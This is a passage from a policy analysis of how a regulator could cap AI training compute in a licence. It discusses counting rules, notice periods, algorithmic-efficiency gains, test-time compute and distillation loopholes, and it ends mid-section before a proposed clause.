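Exempting safety work is more contentious. Casper and colleagues would exempt fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. A better rule for a cap is to exempt testing and count training, including safety training. Testing does not change the model, so exempting it does not let the model become more capable. A developer near its cap might then cut back on safety training, but the regulator can reserve a small, separately approved compute allowance for it.

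The Commission would leave failed and abandoned runs out of the count, as would Erben and colleagues. Casper and colleagues would include them, because developers sometimes train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected versions helped produce the final model. This reasoning is fair for deliberate selection, but it fits badly with a run that failed because of a software fault. Lessons from an abandoned run may also help with several later models, and there is no obvious way to divide the run's compute among them.

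A workable compromise would exempt a failed run from the model's total only if the developer deletes the resulting parameters and uses none of the run's outputs to train anything else. Otherwise a developer could call a run a failure and continue training from its last saved copy.

**Merged runs.** Developers can train several versions of a model in parallel and combine their parameters. Erben and colleagues would count the shared training compute once and add the compute unique to each version. If two versions started from a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and each received another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the merged model would count as 10^26 FLOP.

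One proposal is to count only the largest model when a developer joins existing models into a mixture of experts. Its proponents prefer this looser rule because it is practical, and they accept that it could hide compute. Under a 10^26 cap, a developer could join ten models of 9 × 10^25 each and report 9 × 10^25, although it had used up to ten times as much. The Commission's rule, which counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters, is much safer for a cap.

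### Per run, per model or per year

A limit on each training run is the easiest to evade. The developer could stop just below the limit, save the model, and start a "new" run from there. The MIRI draft partly deals with this by setting the ceiling for further training at a tenth of the main one, but its definitions leave unclear whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. Inspectors could refuse a suspicious series of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but runs below that level need no approval.

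A limit on each model works better. The European Commission treats all development by the original provider, or by someone acting for it, as part of one model's life, from the start of the first large training run through updates after release. If a developer builds a new model from an old one's parameters, the compute used to train the old model counts towards the new model's total. Without that rule, a developer could reset the count by renaming the model.

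A yearly limit covers failed runs and any other work that is hard to assign to a model. Alone, it would be a poor cap, because a developer could put its whole allowance into one very large model. The developer could even draw on two years' allowances for one model, by training a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP model from October to March and counting half towards each year. A licence could combine a limit on each model with a higher limit on all training over any twelve consecutive months, so that a run spanning two calendar years could not be split between two allowances.

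### A worked count

Suppose a developer with a cap of 10^26 FLOP per model trains the 300-billion-parameter model described earlier. After the main run (pre-training), it uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning and 0.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. It also uses 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data and 3 × 10^25 on runs that fail. The table applies different counting rules to these invented figures, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

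| Work | Pre-training only | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Synthetic data | – | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Failed runs | – | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **7.2** | **9.7** | **9.7** | **11.2** | **14.2** |
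| Over the cap of 10? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The developer is 28% below its cap on the narrowest reading and 42% above it on the widest. The table assumes that the synthetic data is reusable and that none of the fine-tuning is exempt as safety work. The SB 53 total is only 3% below the cap, which is well within the usual difference between the two formulas' results. Under the Commission's rules, the developer could reduce its total from 11.2 to 9.7 by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

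The MIRI draft does not fit in the table because it limits each run separately. If a licence used the draft's proportions, with 10^26 for pre-training and 10^25 for each later run, the pre-training would comply but the reinforcement learning would use twice its limit.

A clause that closes most of these gaps might read:

> The licensee shall not cause the cumulative training compute of any model to exceed 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counted equally whatever their number format. This total includes all operations that the licensee, its affiliates or anyone acting for them runs to (a) adjust the model's parameters; (b) generate data or attempts for its training, including any that they discard or publish; or (c) train any other model whose parameters they incorporate into it.

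Under this wording, the example comes to 1.12 × 10^26, which is a breach. The failed runs would count towards the twelve-month limit if the developer had deleted the results and reused nothing.

### Notice before a run starts

To stop a run before it exceeds the cap, the regulator needs to see the developer's plan. The EU AI Act already requires a form of advance notice, on the reasoning that developers have to allocate compute before a large run and so can tell whether it will cross the threshold. The European Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total during training.

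Two weeks is too long to allow for giving notice under a cap. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers make their final commitment of resources between a few days and two weeks before training. A developer that committed three days before the start and then took the full two weeks to give notice would do so on the eleventh day of training, about a quarter of the way through the run in the 42-day example.

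Under the MIRI draft treaty, the developer's government would have to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and provide the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it began, and the treaty's technical body could pause it later if the model showed worrying abilities.

A licence could require the developer to notify the regulator 30 days before a run, covering pre-training and every later stage the developer intends. The notice would give the number and type of chips, expected utilisation, number format, active parameters, training tokens, and shortest and longest likely duration. The regulator could then apply both formulas itself. In the worked example, it would calculate a planned total of 1.12 × 10^26 and refuse permission. The developer could comply by cutting its pre-training data from 40 trillion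 tokens to about 33 trillion.

Developers change their training plans, especially for reinforcement learning, which they may extend because the results are good. Some may also update a model continuously, with no obvious starting date for each run. The licence should therefore require a new notice before any training that would take the model above its approved total. It should also require regular reports of the running count, which inspectors would have to check against the chips. The cluster in the example performs about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so a model at 9.7 × 10^25 would reach the cap in less than two days, and monthly reports would be too infrequent. Once a model passed 90% of its cap, the developer should report daily, and its systems should stop the run automatically at the limit.

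## How better methods weaken a fixed compute cap

Researchers keep improving the design of models, the training procedure and the data, so a developer that keeps exactly to a cap of 10^26 FLOP can still build a more capable model each year. The usual measure of this progress is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Multiplying a training run's compute by the gain in efficiency gives its effective compute:

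*effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the regulator set the cap*

If methods have become three times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP when the cap began. The table shows the effective compute that a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP allows at three rates of improvement from published estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 12 months | After 18 months |
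|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 6× | 6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| 16× | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

After 18 months, the cap is about five times looser at the lowest rate and 64 times looser at the highest, where it would probably not restrain any developer.

### Why the estimates differ

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to the size, training data and performance of language models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false.

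Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached 6× by another route. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability score, and assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on *k*. One LLaMA family gives 4× a year and another gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1× to 50×.

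Judging by their figures, better methods alone would raise a developer's capability score by about 0.3 points a year if its training compute were frozen. Leading models, whose compute was also growing, gained 0.55 points a year. A capped developer would therefore improve at a little over half the normal pace, although its yearly gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

The 16× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most.

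Trend lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. The example comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its author guesses that the true rate is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. Surveys published in 2026 still differ, with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* giving 2× to 6× and *The Closing Window* giving 3× to 60×.

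MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability level falls once another developer has reached it. A developer that is catching up can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, but the leader can't. A developer that was among the leaders when the regulator capped it would therefore probably improve more slowly than 16× a year at first, then speed up once its competitors had pulled ahead.

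### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates mostly assume that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without some of the main innovations from 2012 to 2023. Most made little difference. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

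Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, while the 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of their total came from two changes that favour large runs: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The total is sensitive to their assumptions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an earlier figure of 6,930-fold, which the revised paper roughly halves. Under either figure, only about a 2.6-fold gain, or roughly 9% a year, does not depend on scale.

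A fixed cap would remain effective for a long time if a capped developer could expect efficiency gains of only 9% a year. But the experiments behind that figure used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and did not test better data or reinforcement learning. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which also relies on small experiments, finds that better data contributed more to pre-training progress from 2019 to 2025 than better model designs did. A capped developer can improve its data without a larger training run. Researchers may also have favoured methods that suit large runs because compute was growing. Under a lasting limit, they might find methods that suit small runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests.

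There is also direct evidence that compute matters most at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and attributed 80–90% of the leading models' performance to compute. Shared improvements in method cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, while the compute used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. This suggests a cap would substantially hold back a leading developer. But their data end in March 2025, five months before OpenAI released a model that broke the pattern.

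### A better model from a smaller run

GPT-5 was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but OpenAI probably used less compute to train it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. If a regulator had capped OpenAI's training compute at the amount used for GPT-4.5, OpenAI could still have trained GPT-5.

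A regulator would have struggled to foresee this. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

OpenAI reduced the pre-training compute it needed by concentrating on post-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason at length before answering, which cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match one that had taken $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

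Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total. A cap at GPT-4.5's level might therefore have started to bind again fairly soon, but only after OpenAI had released GPT-5, the model it was supposed to delay. The drop also covers only the final training runs. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, so a limit on research compute might have worked better.

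### Computation after training

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it use more compute on each question. The model might write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and pick the best. This test-time compute does not change the model's parameters, so a cap on training compute does not count it.

The 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 6 × 10^11 operations to generate a token. A 1,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^14 operations, and a 100,000-token answer takes 6 × 10^16. The developer could give every user the longer answers and still report the same training compute.

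Performance tends to rise by a similar amount each time test-time compute increases tenfold, so further gains quickly become expensive. Most customers won't pay for them, but a developer could afford them for its own research, and a criminal might do so for a single dangerous task.

Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of pre-training will become less effective as developers turn to reasoning. The EU AI Act counts the "cumulative compute used for" a model's training, and he doubts that this wording can easily cover capability gained from reasoning. Even a broader definition would work poorly in a training cap, because nobody knows before releasing a model how many questions people will ask it. Limits on hardware or deployment are better suited to test-time compute.

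### Would a cap slow the search for better methods?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap could in principle slow the progress that weakens it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation and hardware used in the original research for 36 pre-training innovations behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than was used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips to test.

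Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limits he modelled were far stricter than a cap on individual models. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10^21 FLOP, so a developer under a 10^26 FLOP cap could run an experiment about 100,000 times larger.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything companies kept secret, and it treats a minor improvement as equal to a major one. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The Transformer shows why the two findings can both be reasonable. By Barnett's estimate, its inventors used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips, but most of its advantage appeared in much larger runs.

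Developing new methods also takes increasing amounts of compute. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation, excluding those that need almost no compute, will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might slow research, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP would be 100 times the projected requirement. The capped developer could also adopt whatever its competitors publish, so the regulator should expect methods to keep improving and plan to lower the cap.

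### Lowering the cap on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to write the reductions into the licence from the start:

*C(t) = C₀ / g^t*

Here *C₀* is the original cap, *g* is the assumed efficiency gain per year, and *t* is the time in years. With *C₀* at 10^26 and *g* at 3, the cap falls to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. If methods do improve threefold each year, the cap's value in effective compute stays at 10^26.

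A schedule lets the developer calculate its limit for any future date, but the regulator has to guess *g*. The table shows the cap after 18 months, first in FLOP and then in effective compute at three actual rates of improvement. A result of 1 means the cap is as strict as it was at the start, and a higher number means it is looser.

| Scheduled rate | Cap in FLOP | If the actual rate is 3× | If it is 6× | If it is 16× |
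|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1 | 2.8 | 12 |
| 6× | 6.8 × 10^24 | 0.35 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 16× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1 |

Lowering the cap by 3× a year is the easiest starting rate to defend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three separate estimates of between 3× and 4× a year, including a guess from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If methods actually improve by closer to 10× a year, the cap will still loosen in effect, but by a factor of about 3 each year instead of 10.

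Any single rate for lowering the cap will be unfair to some developers. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, even after allowing for release dates. The schedule would be stricter than the regulator intended for a developer whose methods had improved slowly, and more lenient for one that had made a breakthrough.

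A falling cap also causes problems for existing models. Compute counts over a model's whole life, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would be over the limit about five weeks after a 3× schedule began. The developer could not then fine-tune it, even to fix a security flaw. The licence should let the developer keep any model that complied when it finished training, and should allow a small amount of extra compute for repairs that the regulator approves. New models should meet the limit in force when their training ends. Otherwise the developer could start a run just before a reduction and extend it for months.

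Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls. The cluster of 50,000 H100s in the earlier example would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations. If the cap were cut to a third of its level each year, it would be 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. The same cluster could reach that in just over two days, and about 1,850 chips could reach it in 58 days. Inspectors would therefore have to watch much smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same problem for treaties. *The Closing Window* warns that limits based on compute will probably become unworkable if progress continues for long enough.

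### Reviewing the cap at intervals

The regulator could review the cap at fixed intervals using the latest evidence, instead of guessing the rate in advance. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold but contains no formula for automatic adjustment, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Review is fairer than a schedule because the regulator can consider the developer's own methods, but it is also less certain. The developer cannot plan a large run if it doesn't know next year's limit, and it has an incentive to lobby for a high limit. If methods improve sixfold a year, the cap also loosens by a factor of 6 between annual reviews and about 2.4 between half-yearly ones, and by more if a review is late.

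A licence can combine the two, so that the cap falls automatically if the regulator does nothing:

> The limit on each model's training compute is 10^26 operations when this condition takes effect, and falls by 24% every three months. A new model must comply with the limit in force when its training ends. The regulator may change the rate of reduction for later quarters if it gives three months' notice and publishes its reasons.

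Four cuts of 24% over a year reduce the cap by two-thirds, which matches a rate of 3×. The notice period gives the developer time to adjust its plans, and requiring reasons makes it harder for either side to change the rate for political convenience.

### Stating the cap in effective compute

The regulator could instead write the cap in effective compute. If the developer's methods had become four times as efficient, a cap of 10^26 effective FLOP would allow it 2.5 × 10^25 actual operations. In principle this is the fairest option, because the limit follows the developer's own progress rather than an industry average.

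Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, required new safety tests when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold. According to Epoch AI's post on software progress, the policy also used a figure of 3× a year for progress in post-training, which Anthropic called an "informal estimate" and did not explain. A rough figure is tolerable when an error only changes the timing of a test, but under a cap the same error could decide whether the developer had broken the law.

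The measurement also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with the old LSTM design, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A licence would have to name a reference method and the size of run at which to compare it. Small test runs would be affordable but could miss gains that appear only at scale, while large ones might approach the cap.

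The developer would know far more than the regulator about how well its methods worked, and would gain from understating their effectiveness. If an auditor found a threefold improvement and the developer claimed a twofold one, the permitted run would be 3.3 × 10^25 under the auditor's estimate and 5 × 10^25 under the developer's. Effective compute is therefore more useful as evidence in a review than as the legal limit.

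### Limiting the research itself

The most direct remedy is to stop the capped developer from working on better methods. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support such restrictions, including resident auditors, automated checks of research code, advance review of research plans, and rewards for whistleblowers.

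Some of these measures would be much easier to apply to a licensed developer than to a secret project. The regulator knows where the company's staff and computers are, and can make access to them a condition of the licence. But Scher considers a cluster of around eight H100s effectively undetectable, and Barnett found that about half of past innovations needed no more than that. An employee could test an idea on rented chips, and the company could later present the result as someone else's discovery.

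A research ban would also leave the developer less sure of what it may do than any other remedy would, because no clear line separates work on capability from work on safety or cost. A method that makes training more stable, for example, may improve capability and safety while also lowering cost. The ban could hold back useful safety work, and it would heavily burden researchers who had no part in the breach. The developer's models would still improve under the cap unless the licence also stopped it from adopting methods published elsewhere.

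## Distillation and the reuse of existing models

A capped developer can build on an existing model by fine-tuning it, enlarging it with untrained parameters, or training a new model on text it generated. All three methods rely on earlier computation, so a cap that counts only new computation misses part of the computation used to produce the resulting model.

The per-model clause proposed earlier covers the first two methods, because it counts the compute the developer used to train any model whose parameters go into the new one. It only partly covers the third, distillation, in which a strong model (the teacher) answers a large number of questions and the developer trains another model (the student) on the answers. The clause counts the compute used to generate the answers. But it doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, which is usually far greater, because the student contains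 none of the teacher's parameters.

### How much compute distillation saves

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teacher and student models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured how well each student predicted ordinary text. When a teacher was already available, a student needed less compute to reach a given level of performance than a model trained on raw text. Above a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students, training on raw text did at least as well.

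As a teacher model improves, it becomes harder for a student model to imitate, and eventually the student's performance falls. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. They also found cases where the student outperformed its teacher, so a regulator can't assume that a student will be no more capable than its teacher. Their models were small by frontier standards, and their students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A developer can get those probabilities from its own model, but a customer who buys answers usually sees only the text.

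*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects results for several kinds of reuse and is the best source for a rough estimate of the saving.

| Method | What the developer reuses | Compute saved | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A teacher's outputs | 60% in the best cases | Language models |
| Kickstarting | Guidance from trained agents | About 90% of training steps | Reinforcement-learning agents |
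| Reincarnation | An earlier agent's learning | 90–93% to match it, 50–80% to surpass it | Reinforcement-learning agents |
| Enlargement | A smaller model's parameters | 20–76% | Small language and image models |

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from these and similar results that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. That is generous for language models, because a 60% saving is a factor of 2.5, and some of their other evidence concerns students that are much smaller than their teachers but not necessarily as capable. They acknowledge that most of the experiments weren't designed to measure the saving. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the developer's effective compute would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the lower factor and 10^27 FLOP at the higher.

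Counting rules can't remove all of the saving from enlarging a small model. In one comparison, an enlarged model needed about half the usual compute, even though the small model inside it accounted for only 1% of the total. The saving comes from a better method, so the scheduled reductions in the cap have to allow for it.

### The hidden teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for loopholes in the compute thresholds of the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI (since revoked) and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They describe two ways a developer could get around a threshold. It could distil a model that is below the threshold into a student that is also below it but performs like a larger model. Or it could train an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. The second method works if the regulator looks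 only at models on the market.

Training a new undisclosed teacher model would itself breach a cap. But the developer may already own one that predates the cap, and an affiliate not covered by the licence could train another.

The first proposed remedy is to treat the student as above the threshold whenever its teacher was, which under a cap would prohibit the student. The second is to lower the threshold tenfold for any model made by reuse. This would be crude as a cap, because a developer that took 1% of its training data from a weak teacher would lose 90% of its allowance.

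### Three ways to count a student

Busbridge and colleagues divide the cost of distillation into three parts. Using the approximations behind the usual model formula, these are:

- *student's training ≈ 6 × student's parameters × student's training tokens*
- *teacher's outputs ≈ 2 × teacher's parameters × tokens it processes for the student*
- *teacher's training ≈ 6 × teacher's parameters × teacher's training tokens*

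A cap could count the first part, the first two, or all three. Suppose a developer under a 10^26 cap trains a student with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It spends 3 × 10^24 generating the data, using a teacher that took 5 × 10^26 to train before the cap began. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the totals are:

| Counting rule | Student's training | Teacher's outputs | Teacher's training | Total | Over the cap of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
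| Own training only | 2.0 | – | – | 2.0 | No |
| Plus teacher's outputs | 2.0 | 0.3 | – | 2.3 | No |
| Full inheritance | 2.0 | 0.3 | 50.0 | 52.3 | Yes |

Counting only the compute a developer uses in its own training is the simplest rule to check and the easiest to exploit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the cost of R1, the stronger DeepSeek model that V3 learned from. A compute report with the same omission would be accurate but of very little use to a regulator.

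The rule would also let a developer use test-time compute to train a better model without counting it toward the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each answer can perform like one trained with about 100 times the training compute. Most capabilities level off after that. A developer could have its model reason at length, keep the best answers, and train a successor to produce them directly.

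A cap could count the compute used for the developer's own training plus the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. The European Commission's guidelines come close to this rule, since they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. The rule includes the compute the teacher uses for long reasoning, which can make a large difference when the developer distils on a large scale. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that with budgets above about 10^25 FLOP, a developer gets the best student by using as much compute on the teacher's outputs as on the student's training.

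But generating a small amount of well-chosen data uses very little of a compute cap. A teacher model with one trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^22 operations to write ten billion tokens, which is one five-thousandth of a 10^26 cap. The developer may not need to generate new data, because it can train on answers its teacher has already written for paying customers. The rule should therefore count the compute used to generate every output the developer uses, even if the output was generated for another purpose.

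Under **full inheritance**, the student's total includes all the compute used for its teacher. One proposal adds up the compute behind every model that supplied parameters or training data, then behind the models that supplied those, and so on back to September 2021. Data that provably existed before then needs no further accounting.

Inheritance closes the loophole. When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the budget for a single student, ordinary training always gave a better model of the same size. A capped developer would therefore have no reason to distil. The rule also stops a developer from improving its models in stages. Under the other rules, it could train three generations at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, with each one learning from the last, and never exceed the cap. With inheritance, the second generation would exceed it.

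### What full inheritance would forbid

If the teacher in the example is the developer's main product, every update to that product starts from a total of 5 × 10^26, five times the cap. The developer couldn't fine-tune it to correct a fault, or distil it into a cheaper version for customers who don't need the full model. Even a tiny filter for blocking dangerous requests would count as 5 × 10^26 if it was trained on a few thousand of the product's answers. A cap was attractive compared with revocation because it leaves existing products alone, but this rule would slowly make them obsolete and possibly unsafe.

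AI-written text is now so widespread on the web that a developer collecting public text will unintentionally pick up the outputs of many large models. Read literally, recursive counting would therefore put almost any new language model over the cap. The rule needs to exempt output collected unintentionally in public text, while still counting output that the developer sought out because a strong model wrote it.

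Moving the cut-off to the date of the cap would protect the existing products, but it would also allow the student model in the example, which is the kind of model a cap should delay. To separate the two cases, a licence should apply full inheritance to teachers that the developer or its affiliates train after the cap takes effect, and set a different limit for older teachers. Full inheritance is reasonable for the new teachers because no customers depend on them yet.

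### Teachers that belong to someone else

A capped developer could also distil a competitor's model, and events in 2026 suggest this would be hard to stop. In February OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models through distillation, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other laboratories of "industrial-scale campaigns" against its Claude models. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made a similar charge against organisations based mainly in China. He described tens of thousands of surrogate accounts set up to avoid detection (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called unjustified suppression of Chinese companies.

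Three US security agencies followed in September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It names six companies and alleges that they took billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges. They bought access through cloud providers, through resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity, and through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When a seller blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

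These accusations come from the companies that lost the data and from a government competing with China, and some details are unreliable. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The general picture is still plausible. A few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of a large pre-training dataset, so if the agencies are right that such data is central to these companies' development, a rule that counts only the compute used to generate it will miss most of its value.

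The agencies advise sellers to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer could need. They also suggest quietly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. Neither measure helps if the distiller gets the data from a third party. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent.

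A licensing regulator is better placed than the sellers because it can inspect the buyer. It could require the capped developer to record the source of all its training data, including any model that generated it, and to declare every payment for model access or conversation data. It could also ask other licensed developers to report large sales to the capped company. None of this is standard practice yet. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check on whether someone has used distillation to get around a threshold.

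When a developer pays to use another company's model as a teacher, it rarely knows how much compute the seller used, which makes that compute hard to count. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price paid and the market cost of computing. This is adequate for the compute used to generate the outputs, but gives little indication of how much was used to train the teacher. If the seller also holds a licence, the regulator will already have the training figure and can apply it without telling the buyer. If the seller is foreign or unlicensed, the regulator would have to make its own estimate and let the buyer challenge it.

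**Open-weight models**, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder case. Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train a free model from an unrelated company, because everyone has access to the model and its history is often impossible to trace. That is sensible for a threshold, but under a cap it would let the developer download a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and add up to 10^26 of its own. The developer should be free to use such a model unchanged, like anyone else, but further training should fall under the same limit as further training of its own older models.

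Affiliates should get no such allowance. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership, so that partners can't divide a project by passing a partly trained open model between them. A cap needs the same definition for teacher models, because otherwise a parent company or foreign subsidiary could train the large model and give its outputs to the developer.

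### A separate limit on further training

MIRI's draft treaty counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, however extensive, and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. The existing model can stay in use and receive small updates, but nobody can use it as the starting point for a much larger one.

The definition has a gap. A new student model trained on an old model's answers has fresh parameters, so its training seems to count as pre-training, which has a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A developer could therefore use ten times as much compute to distil an old model as to fine-tune it. Scher and colleagues include a second safeguard: runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and their definition of methods includes data generation. A licence without such a list should put fine-tuning and distillation of an older model under one shared limit.

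The limit could be a percentage of the original training compute or a fixed amount. Pistillo and Villalobos prefer a percentage. They would count fine-tuning towards a threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the model's original training compute, because published data suggest that a clearly measurable improvement takes about 14.4% more compute. They wanted to spare the many people who adapt open models, including the makers of more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama on Hugging Face.

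That concern doesn't arise when the cap binds a single company, and a percentage gives the largest allowance to whoever has the largest old model. For the teacher in the example, 15% would be 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times what the student used. A smaller amount of training isn't always harmless either. Pistillo and Villalobos mention UL2R, a technique that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks using only 0.1–1% as much compute as its pre-training.

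A fixed limit avoids this, and MIRI's figure of 10^23 FLOP suits a licence well, although MIRI chose it to go with a far lower cap. For a model with one trillion active parameters, that is enough to fine-tune on about 17 billion tokens, which should cover most corrections and minor updates. It is 0.02% of the example teacher's training compute, well below the range in which UL2R worked. Keeping MIRI's ratio of one to ten instead would give 10^25 FLOP, or 2% of the teacher's training compute, which could be enough for a substantial upgrade. A hundred H100 chips could reach the lower limit in about a month, however, so the regulator would have to rely more on the developer's training records than on watching large clusters.

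A clause on these lines might read:

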